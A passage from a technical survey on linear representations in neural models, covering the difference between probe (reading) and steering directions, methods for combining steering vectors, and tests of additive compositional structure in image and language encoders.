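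*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses the same geometry to separate the assumption that a model represents features as vectors from the assumption that a linear probe can read them. People often merge the two. In the paper's illustration, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles, but the probes still recover both features perfectly because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's vector.

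### Word pairs and the causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) derived the difference between reading and steering from how a language model chooses its next word. The model turns the text so far into a representation z and stores a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(⟨z, γ(y)⟩).

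They define a concept through counterfactual pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man), and those of all similar pairs point the same way, their shared direction is the concept's output-side vector. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are ⟨z, γ(queen) − γ(king)⟩, because everything else in the two probabilities cancels. The output-side vector is therefore a reading direction: its inner product with z gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. A trained probe can differ from this vector. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for French might also respond to gender, but the output-side vector would not.

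To find vectors for steering, Park, Choe and Veitch compare contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They call two concepts causally separable if the concepts can vary independently. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all the combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable. If two contexts differ in the probabilities they give to one concept but agree on every concept separable from it, the difference between their representations is an input-side vector for that concept. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that this vector has a positive inner product with the concept's output-side vector and a zero inner product with the output-side vectors of all separable concepts. A column of A⁺ meets the same condition. Adding the input-side vector for gender therefore raises the odds of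 "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged.

They calculate input-side vectors from output-side ones because suitable pairs of contexts are hard to find. This requires a causal inner product, a rule uᵀMv under which the output-side vectors of separable concepts are at right angles. Training does not determine M, because the model's predictions stay the same under any invertible linear change of its latent space. Once we have M, multiplying an output-side vector by it gives the input-side vector. In the two-atom example, M has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). The inner product of a₁ and a₂ is then zero, and Ma₁ is (1, −0.75), the steering direction from before.

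To estimate M, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman, though the two could easily be correlated in ordinary text. Under this assumption, the inverse covariance matrix of the vocabulary vectors, Cov(γ)⁻¹, is a causal inner product if there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions. This is a demanding condition, since the model they tested would need 4,096 such concepts.

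Even then, the assumption doesn't determine M completely. In d dimensions, M has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, and the right angles impose only d(d − 1)/2 conditions, so d numbers remain free. Park, Choe and Veitch have no principle for choosing them and set them all to 1. This choice affects the length of the steering vectors for the mutually separable concepts, but not their direction. It also affects the angles between concepts that are not separable, so a measured angle between two verb tenses, for instance, partly reflects the choice.

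### Tests in LLaMA-2

They tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, using 27 concepts: 22 from a standard collection of analogies, four pairs of languages, and the difference between common and rare words. For each word pair, they averaged the vector differences of all the other pairs for the same concept and measured how well the pair's own difference lined up with this average. For 26 concepts, the word pairs lined up much better than random pairs did. The exception was "thing to part", which showed no common direction.

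Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the estimated inner product, and the exceptions tended to be related concepts, such as different verb forms. The output-side vector for French-to-Spanish also worked as a probe, separating random passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, which the male-to-female vector could not do.

The steering test used contexts that called for the word "king" and added the male-to-female vector, multiplied by Cov(γ)⁻¹, to their representations. The odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while the odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed. After "Long live the", the most likely word went from "king" to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. At 0.4, the five most likely words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

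The last three words are odd ways to complete the phrase, and a test that compares only "king", "queen" and "King" would miss them. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the earlier work, whose three authors also worked on the new paper, because the odds within a chosen pair can stay constant while probability moves to unrelated words. It also objects to adding a probe to a representation at all. A probe is a function that takes a representation and returns a number, so it is a different type of object from a step in the latent space. Treating one as the other makes sense only if ordinary distances in that space are meaningful.

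Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe β to the average of the vocabulary vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions, and then finds the representation that produces this new average. For small steps, this moves z along Cov(γ | z)⁻¹β. The formula resembles the one from 2023, but the covariance now weights each word by its current probability, so the steering direction changes as z moves. They prove that, among all representations with the desired probe value, dual steering finds the one whose predictions differ least from the original predictions, as measured by KL divergence.

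One experiment steered verbs towards the third person in Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. Adding the probe directly moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains" and from "operate" to "operates". Another experiment steered "a photo of one cat" towards dogs in MetaCLIP-2, a model of images and captions, and the direct method temporarily ranked a picture with both a cat and a dog first. The direct method did better when the added vector was the mean difference between representations with and without the concept, although the ranking of unrelated words could still shift. The theory covers only the final layer, where z determines the predictions directly, but most steering takes place in earlier layers.

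### Why average differences can steer

Many concepts have no word pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no single word makes "The earth is flat" false. Word pairs are also ambiguous. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead take pairs of contrasting prompts, subtract one prompt's representation from the other's, scale each difference to length 1 and add them up. This sum is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the concept's direction if the scaled differences scatter evenly around that direction.

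In LLaMA-2 Chat models, the result was close to the plain mean difference, even with only six pairs of examples. It also hardly mattered whether they measured length in the ordinary way or with the covariance of the vocabulary vectors, which they attribute to the covariance stretching most directions by similar amounts. If so, the causal inner product may not differ much from the ordinary one in these models. In a steering test on LLaMA-2 7B, their vectors moved "king" towards "queen" or "King" as intended, while vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, moved it the opposite way. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, which might explain the reversal. But the French-to-Spanish component also affected capitalisation, which a wrong sign wouldn't explain.

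Rajendran and colleagues give a reason why mean differences should work for steering. They treat truth as a concept A, with valuation b₀ for false answers and b₁ for true ones, so the ideal steering vector is A⁺(b₁ − b₀). We don't know A, but we can collect questions that each have a true and a false answer. The difference between the representations of the two answers is A⁺(b₁ − b₀) plus a remainder rᵢ for everything else that differs between them. Rajendran and colleagues argue that if the questions are diverse, the remainders point in unrelated directions and cancel in the average. If truth is a single atom a, the mean difference is parallel to a.

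Averaging over more questions cancels only the random part of the remainders. If true answers tend to be longer or more cautious than false ones, that difference stays in the average however many questions we use. The argument also works only for concepts at right angles to truth. Suppose truth is a₁ and politeness is a₂ in the two-atom example, and the two answers to each question are equally polite. Every difference between paired answers is then a multiple of (1, −0.75), the only direction that changes truth without changing politeness. The remainders don't cancel, and the average recovers the steering direction for truth rather than the atom, which is an advantage if the goal is steering.

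Rajendran and colleagues tested mean differences on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, using the original LLaMA 7B. They built on Li and colleagues' Inference-Time Intervention, which adds vectors inside selected attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words. They also tried a steering matrix, which calculates a new steering vector for each question by giving more weight to differences from similar training questions.

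| Method | Multiple-choice accuracy | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The steering matrix was 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the mean difference, but it shifted the model's predictions on ordinary text about 50% more, as measured by KL divergence. Accuracy rises with KL divergence throughout the table. The probe may therefore have done worse than the mean difference because it was a worse direction or because it changed the model less. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence.

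### Probes and mean differences at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made this comparison in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, for truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews. They adjusted the strength of each vector until it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They also tested a whole range of directions between a probe and the mean difference Δμ, given by

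w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance of the representations within each class (for example, among true answers). As λ grows, w approaches the mean difference. When λ is small, w becomes a probe that gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class vary a lot.

The two-atom example shows why such a correction helps with reading. Suppose two classes differ on average only in concept 1, and the two concepts vary independently within each class. The class means then differ by a multiple of (1, −0.75), the steering direction. But a probe along this direction would pick up variation in concept 2, which is unrelated to the class. Multiplying the mean difference by Σ⁻¹ turns it into a multiple of (1, 0), the reading direction. The method for word pairs does the reverse, using an inverse covariance to turn a reading direction into a steering direction.

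In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe differed from the best steering direction. Reading worked best when λ was close to the average variance within a class. At that setting, the probe scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which brings the direction closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model and found the same pattern in 59 of 60 cases.

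How much the choice of direction matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probes and the steering tests used matching texts, so the exact position of the best steering direction is uncertain.

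Reading and steering directions also behave differently when researchers transfer them between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between two models' representations of neutral text. They transferred steering vectors with the map from the first model to the second. They transferred probes with the transpose of the reverse map, because a transferred probe has to take the second model's representations as input. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. Transferred mean-difference steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the second model's own vector, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 pairs. But nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds set in advance.

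The mean difference does not always steer best. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, such as a request for JSON and a request for plain text. The mean difference separated the cases best but steered badly, scoring 0.156 and producing many refusals and repetitions. The average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, scored 0.530. Another probe scored 0.276, but 98.3% of its outputs turned out to be repetition loops, so steering scores are unreliable unless someone also checks the text. A different vector steered better in Sadeghi and Becker's study, but in both studies the vector that read the concept best was not the one that steered best.

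A reading direction can still be good enough to steer with. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), researchers used 200 questions to learn a direction for answer correctness, then added it to the activations of six models as the models answered 617 other questions. In Qwen2-7B, changing the steering strength from its most negative to its most positive value had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction had no significant effect.

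### Steering two concepts at once

If the linear picture is right, we can change several concepts at once by adding their steering directions. In the two-atom example, adding both columns of A⁻¹ gives (1, 0.5), which raises each concept by exactly 1. Adding the two reading directions instead gives (1.6, 0.8), which raises each concept by 1.6. Subtracting a₂ from a₁ raises concept 1 and lowers concept 2 by only 0.4 each. So reading directions with a positive inner product overshoot when we push both concepts the same way and undershoot when we push them in opposite ways.

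Steering vectors for different traits often overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine (the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1) of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone. The vectors also differ in length, so the longest can dominate a sum. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), every method of applying two vectors at once weakened the traits by at least 15%, and one trait often came through more strongly than the other.

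Steering vectors combine better when they are nearly at right angles. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined a vector for the output language with one for conciseness in four Llama and Qwen models, adding each at the layer where it worked best on its own. With both vectors, Llama-3.1-8B answered an English question about vaccination in brief German. The combination became less reliable in later layers, where the cosine between the two vectors was higher.

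Two steering directions can be far from orthogonal without interfering. Those in the two-atom example have a cosine of −0.6, yet they add perfectly because neither affects the other's concept. The vectors in these experiments are mean differences, so mixed examples may cause both the high cosine and the interference. If the warm replies in a dataset are also more flattering than the cold ones, the warmth vector contains some flattery, which raises its cosine with the flattery vector and makes the two interfere.

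In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the interference between steering vectors. They placed the vectors in the columns of a matrix, used its pseudo-inverse to read off a coordinate for each trait, set these coordinates to the desired values and converted the result back. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs had a cosine similarity of 0.87. When the researchers changed the strength of the coordination vector, the standard deviation of the power score averaged 2.17 with plain addition and 1.11 with their method.

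The inverse accounts for only part of this improvement. The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness were almost at right angles (a cosine of 0.03), so there was little overlap for an inverse to correct, yet the variation in the wealth score still fell from 0.57 to 0.22. Much of the benefit probably comes from setting a trait to a fixed value instead of pushing every representation by the same amount. When Ogasawara and colleagues set the values one after the other without the inverse, only the trait they set second was very stable, whereas the order made no difference when they used the inverse.

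Their main example was a therapy chatbot, which should be warm without being sycophantic. The unsteered model chose the warm answer to 61.5% of test questions and the sycophantic answer to 85%. Steering against sycophancy reduced sycophantic answers to 46%, but it also reduced warm answers to 26.5%. Adding the warmth vector raised warm answers only to 30%, and the method with the inverse raised them to 43%, still well below the original 61.5%. When the researchers plotted their training examples, they found hardly any that were warm but not sycophantic, even though they had designed each example to show only one of the traits.

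## When is a composite concept the sum of its parts?

In one sense, it always is. Take a composite concept, as Rajendran and colleagues define it, whose map A has independent rows. If an input has representation z and valuation b = Az, we can add and subtract A⁺Az to get

z = A⁺b + (I − A⁺A)z,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The first term is the sum of the atoms' steering directions, each multiplied by its valuation. The second term has valuation zero for every atom, so it is the part of z that the concept ignores.

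For the cherry, with redness 10 and size 2, the first term is 10 × (4, 1, −1)/9 + 2 × (−2, 4, 5)/9 = (4, 2, 0), and the ignored part is (1, −2, 2).

This identity holds for every vector, even one from a network with random weights, so it is no evidence about how an encoder represents combinations. The ignored part could still depend on redness and size in any way. The valuations can also interact. For example, red spheres could have higher redness valuations than red cubes of the same colour.

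### One vector for each attribute value

Additive decomposition is a stronger claim, about the whole vector. Suppose objects have two attributes, colour (red or blue) and shape (cube or sphere), and we have one vector for each of the four combinations, such as the embedding of the caption "a red cube". These vectors have an additive decomposition if

z(colour, shape) = m + v_colour + v_shape

for every combination. Here m is a shared mean, v_red is the same for cubes and spheres, and v_cube is the same for red and blue objects. With more attributes, the sum has one value vector for each. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call the value vectors "ideal words" and prove four basic results about them.

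The first result is that the vectors are additive exactly when the difference between the vectors for two combinations does not depend on the values those combinations share. For example, the step from red cube to blue cube must equal the step from red sphere to blue sphere, so the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram.

The second result is that additive vectors span at most 1 + Σ(n_i − 1) dimensions, where n_i is the number of values of attribute i. The mean contributes at most one dimension, and each attribute contributes at most n_i − 1. MIT-States, a dataset of labelled photographs, has 115 adjectives and 245 nouns, which make 28,175 combinations. If their vectors were additive, they would span at most 1 + 114 + 244 = 359 dimensions, whereas 28,175 unrelated vectors would span an entire 768-dimensional space, so additivity is exceptional. Additivity also reduces the computation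 needed to compare an image with all 28,175 labels, because we can compute only 360 inner products, one for each adjective and one for each noun, and add them in pairs.

The third result is that the value vectors are unique except for shifts that cancel in the sum. For example, adding (5, 7) to both colour vectors and subtracting it from both shape vectors leaves every sum the same. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, also prove that no other kind of change does this. We can rule out these shifts by centring, which means requiring the value vectors of each attribute to sum to zero. After centring, v_red represents how red differs from the average of the listed colours. Adding green to the list would usually change v_red, but not the difference v_red − v_blue.

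When the vectors are not exactly additive, the fourth result gives the best additive approximation, the one with the smallest total squared distance from the original vectors. Here m is the mean of all the vectors, and v_red is the mean of the red vectors minus m. The approximation is the same whichever inner product we use to measure distance, which matters because the data do not determine which one to use.

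### A worked example

Suppose an encoder with two dimensions produces the vectors in the second column of this table.

| Combination | Vector | Additive approximation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (4, 1) | (4, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Red sphere | (4, 3) | (4, 3.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Blue cube | (2, 1) | (2, 1.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Blue sphere | (2, 5) | (2, 4.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The mean of the four vectors is (3, 2.5). The red vectors average (4, 2), so v_red = (1, −0.5) and v_blue = (−1, 0.5). The cubes average (3, 1), so v_cube = (0, −1.5) and v_sphere = (0, 1.5). Adding the mean, v_red and v_cube gives (4, 0.5), which differs from the true vector by 0.5 in the second coordinate. The other three sums differ from their true vectors by the same amount.

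The vectors fail the difference test because the step from red to blue is (−2, 0) for cubes and (−2, 2) for spheres. They still satisfy the dimension bound, since they span two dimensions and the bound allows three. Satisfying the bound is necessary for additivity but not sufficient.

We can give some values more weight in the averages. Trager and colleagues suggest this for phrases such as "green house", whose special meaning would otherwise affect the vector for "green". In the example, giving cubes three times the weight of spheres halves the error for cubes to 0.25 and raises the error for spheres to 0.75. No weighting can remove the error, because the two colour steps differ by 2, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 2.

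The error is larger for a combination that we leave out. If the vectors were additive, we could calculate blue sphere from the other three as blue cube + red sphere − red cube, just as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". Here the result is (2, 3), but the true vector is (2, 5). The error of 2 is four times the remainder in the table, because averaging spreads the mismatch over all four vectors. The error on a new combination can therefore be much larger than the remainder on known ones.

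Uselis and colleagues score the fit by the share of the variation that the additive part explains. In the example, the squared remainders add up to 1 and the squared distances from the mean to 15, so the score is 14/15, or 93%. But even four random vectors in a high-dimensional space would score about 67%, because four vectors can vary around their mean in three independent ways and the additive part covers two of them, colour and shape. With ten colours and ten shapes, it covers 18 of 99, so random vectors would score about 18%.

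The score also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we stretch the first coordinate tenfold, the score rises to 99.8%, although the vectors are no closer to passing the difference test. Uselis and colleagues therefore rescale the space before scoring, so that a few dominant directions don't inflate the score.

### Readable but not additive

The same four vectors show that a concept can be linearly readable even when the representation is not additive. An object is red if the first coordinate is above 3, and it is a sphere if the second coordinate is above 2. Both rules correctly classify all four combinations. A threshold only requires the red vectors to be on the correct side of a boundary, at any distance from it.

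Exact valuations are a stricter requirement. The first coordinate measures colour exactly, with valuation 4 for both red objects and 2 for both blue ones, but no atom measures shape exactly. The two cubes differ only in the first coordinate, so an atom that gives them the same valuation must give that coordinate zero weight. Such an atom gives the two spheres different valuations, because their second coordinates are 3 and 5.

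If every atom's valuation depended on only one attribute, each steering direction would have a multiplier that depends on one attribute, so the first term of the opening identity, A⁺b, would be additive. Only the ignored part could then break additivity. For example, in the encoder (r, s, rs), where r is redness and s is size, the first term is (r, s, 0), which is additive, and the ignored part is (0, 0, rs), which is not. Uselis and colleagues prove a similar result for probes that always give one score to the correct value of an attribute and another to every wrong value, showing that the part of the representation these probes read is additive.

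These probes generally need many more dimensions than ordinary classifiers, which only have to give the correct value the highest score. For six attributes with ten values each, these probes need at least 55 dimensions, while ordinary classifiers can work in six. High accuracy from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence of additivity.

### Additive but not readable

A linear projection can isolate each attribute's value vector in an additive representation if the attributes occupy independent subspaces. An attribute's subspace consists of all weighted sums of its centred value vectors. Subspaces are independent if no non-zero vector in one is a sum of vectors from the others.

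We can test this on the additive approximations in the table. Changing blue to red adds (2, −1), and changing cube to sphere adds (0, 3). The atom (1, 0) is orthogonal to the shape step and gives 4 for red and 2 for blue. The atom (1, 2) is orthogonal to the colour step, since 2 − 2 = 0, and gives 5 for both cubes and 11 for both spheres. Shape now has an exact atom, which it lacked before the vectors were made additive.

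The differences between value vectors are steering directions, since adding one changes a single attribute and leaves the other unchanged. For colour, the steering direction (2, −1) again differs from the reading direction (1, 0), because the steering directions for colour and shape are not at right angles.

Without independent subspaces, a representation can be perfectly additive even when its concepts can't be read from it. Suppose a one-dimensional encoder has mean 0 and value vectors 1 for red, −1 for blue, 1 for cube and −1 for sphere. Red sphere and blue cube are then both encoded as 0, so no probe can tell them apart. Neither additivity nor readability implies the other.

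### Conditional independence

In models such as CLIP, the log-probability that a caption and an image occur together is ⟨z, w⟩ plus a constant, where z is the caption vector and w is the image vector. Trager and colleagues prove that if the image vectors span the latent space, the caption vectors are additive exactly when the attributes are conditionally independent given the image. Conditional independence means that, for each image, the probability of "red cube" equals the probability of "red" times the probability of "cube", and likewise for the other combinations. These are the model's own probabilities, restricted to the captions under study.

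One direction of the proof is short. If z = m + v_red + v_cube, then exp(⟨z, w⟩) is a product of three factors, one each for the mean, red and cube, so additive vectors give probabilities that multiply.

For the other direction, let d be the red cube vector minus the red sphere vector, minus the blue cube vector, plus the blue sphere vector. By the difference test, the four vectors are additive exactly when d = 0. If colour and shape are independent given an image with vector w, the odds of red against blue are the same for cubes as for spheres, so ⟨d, w⟩ = 0. If this holds for image vectors that span the whole space, d must be zero. The same argument works for any number of attributes and values.

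In the worked example, d = (0, 2). For an image with w = (1, 0), red is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as blue for both shapes. For an image with w = (0, 1), red and blue are equally likely for cubes, but blue is 7.4 times as likely as red for spheres. If every image vector were a multiple of (1, 0), the attributes would be independent for every image even though the caption vectors are not additive. The theorem therefore requires image vectors that span the space.

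The condition requires attributes to be independent given an image, not independent in the world. Lemons are usually yellow and limes are usually green, and a model can reflect this and still satisfy the condition, because it applies to one image at a time. The condition fails for a dim photograph that could show either a yellow lemon or a green lime, because the likely color then depends on which fruit it is. It can fail even for a clear photograph of a lemon, because the probability of a very unlikely caption such as "green lime" must still exactly equal the probability of "green" times the probability of "lime".

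### Two weaker conditions

Trager and colleagues therefore consider two weaker conditions. The first requires only that, for a given image, the most likely value of each attribute does not depend on the values of the other attributes. Replacing the caption vectors with their additive approximations then leaves the model's top choice unchanged. This is because the value vectors are built from averages, and if red scores highest for both cubes and spheres, it also scores highest on average.

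In the worked example, an image with w = (2, 1) meets this condition. Red scores higher than blue for both cubes (9 to 5) and spheres (11 to 9), and sphere scores higher than cube for both colours. Red sphere has the highest score with both the original vectors and the approximations. An image with w = (3, 4) does not meet the condition, because red scores higher for cubes (16 to 10) but blue scores higher for spheres (26 to 24). Blue sphere has the highest score with the original vectors, but red sphere has the highest score with the approximations. The condition fails for a quarter of the possible directions of w.

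The second condition requires the full ranking of each attribute's values to stay the same regardless of the other attributes' values. If this holds for image vectors in every direction, the caption vectors must be exactly additive. But real images need not cover every direction, so a model could meet the condition on every real photograph without having additive caption vectors. For the same reason, a classifier that works well with value vectors shows that the first condition mostly holds for the test images, not that the representation is a sum.

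### Additivity on a sphere

CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, which restricts exact additivity further. Four additive vectors form a parallelogram. If they all have length 1, its corners lie on a circle, so it must be a rectangle. The colour step must therefore be at right angles to the shape step.

One alternative is to adapt addition to the curved surface. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) builds on a framework called Geodesically Decomposable Embeddings, which searches for the directions of attribute values in the flat space that touches the surface at the mean of the embeddings. This framework also applies to hyperbolic embeddings, which lie in a space that curves like a saddle.

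### Letting the weights vary

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, use a looser definition, under which a combination is compositional if its vector is a sum of its parts' vectors with any positive weights. When they decompose the embeddings of individual inputs, the weights can differ between inputs.

Once we subtract the mean, the four vectors in the worked example meet this definition exactly. Red cube becomes (1, −1.5), which is v_red + ⅔v_cube, and red sphere becomes v_red + ⅔v_sphere. For the blue objects, the weight on shape is 4/3, so the encoder represents shape along the same direction for both colours, but twice as strongly for blue objects. Under Trager and colleagues' definition, this is a failure of additivity, but Stein and colleagues' definition allows it.

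The looser definition suits attributes that vary in strength, since a photograph can show a faint or vivid red. But it is easy to satisfy in two dimensions, where positive multiples of two vectors cover the wedge between them. It is a much stronger requirement in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where the vector for a combination must lie in the plane of its two parts. Even there, when the fit is good, we can't predict the vector for a new combination unless we know its weights.

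Stein and colleagues argue that compositionality follows with high probability in high dimensions, but their proof assumes that the vectors for different combinations are independent random draws. They show that a combination's vector is correlated with the vectors for its own two values and nearly uncorrelated with the vectors for other values, which is a weaker property than being the sum of its two value vectors. If the vectors for the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes were drawn this way, sums of a colour vector and a shape vector would explain only about half of the variation.

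The experiments by Stein and colleagues give better evidence. They show that vectors which detect concepts well do not always combine well. The researchers extracted concept vectors from CLIP embeddings of simple coloured shapes, using several automatic methods. The vectors from one method, a form of matrix factorisation, separated images with a concept from those without it at an average score of 0.907, where chance is 0.5. But when the researchers used the scores for single concepts to predict combinations such as "red sphere", the mean average precision was only 0.78. It was 1.00 when they used the plain averages of the labelled embeddings as concept vectors. Both tests used the same embeddings, so the problem was the choice of vectors, not the encoder.

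### Other ways of combining parts

Addition is only one way to combine parts. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) proposed a more general measure called tree reconstruction error. It requires a known structure for each input, such as a tree that joins "red" to "cube". The researcher chooses a distance and a composition function, which turns the vectors for two parts into a vector for the whole. An optimiser then searches for the part vectors that, once composed, best reproduce the encoder's outputs. The error is the average distance that remains between the composed vectors and those outputs. With addition and ordinary distance, the error in the worked example is 0.5.

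The error is zero exactly when the encoder's outputs follow the chosen composition function. If every input has its own tree and the function can be anything, we can always make the error zero by defining the composition of "red" and "cube" as whatever vector the encoder produces for a red cube. A zero error is therefore informative only if we restrict the function in advance, as with the choice of encoder in the definition of a concept.

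Addition is sometimes too strong a restriction because it ignores order. A green square followed by a blue triangle has the same four parts as a green triangle followed by a blue square, so the sums are equal. For such cases, Andreas used the function Aθ + Bθ′, where θ and θ′ are the vectors for the two parts and A and B are learned matrices. The result is still linear in the parts, but the vector that "square" contributes now depends on its position.

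Researchers also differ in where they get the part vectors. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies Andreas's error to phrases in language models, but takes the vector for each part from the model and fits only the composition function. This is a harder test than searching for the part vectors that fit best, because the value vector for red is an average over combinations and need not resemble the embedding of the word "red" on its own. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) tests the additive case on words, sentences and knowledge graph entries.

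A low reconstruction error does not make a representation useful. An encoder that gives every input the same vector has zero error, since all its value vectors can be zero. Andreas found this problem when he trained 100 pairs of networks to play a communication game. One network saw two objects and sent a coded message, and the other had to work out the objects' attributes. Codes with lower error had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and new combinations (error and gap had a correlation of 0.50), but they also earned lower rewards overall (a correlation of 0.57). Many low-error codes were trivial, such as sending the same message every time. Low error was also not necessary for success on new combinations. Two codes with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same reward on them, 0.61 and 0.59.

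## How closely do real models fit the additive account?

In trained image encoders of the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of value vectors explain roughly half of the variation in the part of the embedding that linear probes use. The sums explain less in an untrained network, and they would explain all of this variation if the additive decomposition were exact. Only a few tests have been done on language models, and they measure different things.

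### Measuring the fit

The basic score, R², is the share of variation that the additive approximation explains. For the four vectors representing red and blue cubes and spheres, it was 0.93. Stretching one coordinate can inflate R², so Uselis and colleagues first whiten the embeddings, rescaling the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. The four vectors then score 0.95, and stretching or slanting the original coordinates cannot change that score.

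Whitening also helps detect an encoder that ignores one of the attributes. Uselis and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional representation that encoded only the first of two attributes. Its R² before whitening was still 0.991, because the first attribute produced nearly all the variation. Whitening gave the noise the same weight as the signal, and the score fell to 0.564. A score near one half can therefore come from a mixture of directions that fit very well and directions that hardly fit.

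Before whitening, Uselis and colleagues also discard part of each embedding. They train a linear probe for every value of every attribute and keep only the part of the embedding that lies in the span of the probes' weight vectors (the set of all their weighted sums). This removes information unrelated to the listed attributes, but also makes the test more lenient. In the non-additive encoder (r, s, rs), for example, probes for redness and size need only the first two entries. If they use nothing else, the projection deletes the product rs and the encoder gets a perfect score. So this "projected R²" measures only whether the part of an embedding that the probes use is additive.

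The second measurement is of the angles between value vectors. Uselis and colleagues centre the value vectors of each attribute, scale them to length 1 and average the absolute cosines between pairs. The average is 0 if the vectors in every pair are at right angles and 1 if they point in the same or opposite directions. They compare pairs from different attributes, such as red and cube, with pairs from the same attribute, such as red and blue.

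Part of the similarity within an attribute results from centring. Centred value vectors sum to zero, so the two vectors of a two-valued attribute are exact opposites and always score 1, while three vectors of equal length always score 0.5. The cosines are also computed in the original space, without projection or whitening, so unlike the whitened R² they depend on the choice of coordinates.

Finally, they test whether linear classifiers work on new combinations. They train one classifier per attribute on 10% of the combinations, test it on unseen ones, and average the accuracy over attributes. High average accuracy is easier to achieve than getting every attribute of an image right. If six classifiers were each 90% accurate and made independent errors, all six would be right on only about 53% of the images.

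### The survey of image encoders

Uselis and colleagues tested 28 encoders with between 22 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The CLIP and SigLIP models learned to match images with captions, while the DINO models learned from images alone. The main tests used three datasets that contain one image for every combination of attribute values:

| Dataset | Images | Attributes (number of values) | Combinations |
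|---|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | Computer-rendered animals in realistic scenes | background (64), animal (68), size (3), texture (3) | 39,168 |
| dSprites | Simple flat shapes | colour (10), shape (3), size (6), orientation (10), horizontal position (10), vertical position (10) | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | Photographs of an object on a robot arm | colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), horizontal axis (10), vertical axis (10) | 64,800 |

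The trained encoders had a projected R² of 0.4 to 0.6. A CLIP-type network with random weights scored 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the dataset, and every trained encoder scored higher than it on every dataset. The trained encoders had fairly similar scores, whether or not they had learned from captions.

The untrained network is a much stricter baseline than chance. On grids this large, unrelated random vectors would have a plain R² close to zero, because the additive part covers very few of the degrees of freedom (43 of 179,999 for dSprites). The untrained network probably does better because some additive structure is already present in the pixels and survives a random transformation. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks can be due to training, and that difference is small on at least one dataset.

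Uselis and colleagues also examined what the additive part leaves out. They found that this remainder was spread over many directions with none dominant, and concluded that it had no simple structure. But whitening makes such a spread almost inevitable, because it gives every direction the same total variance and so limits how much of the remainder any one direction can hold. The remainder could be spread this way even if colour and shape interacted according to a strict rule.

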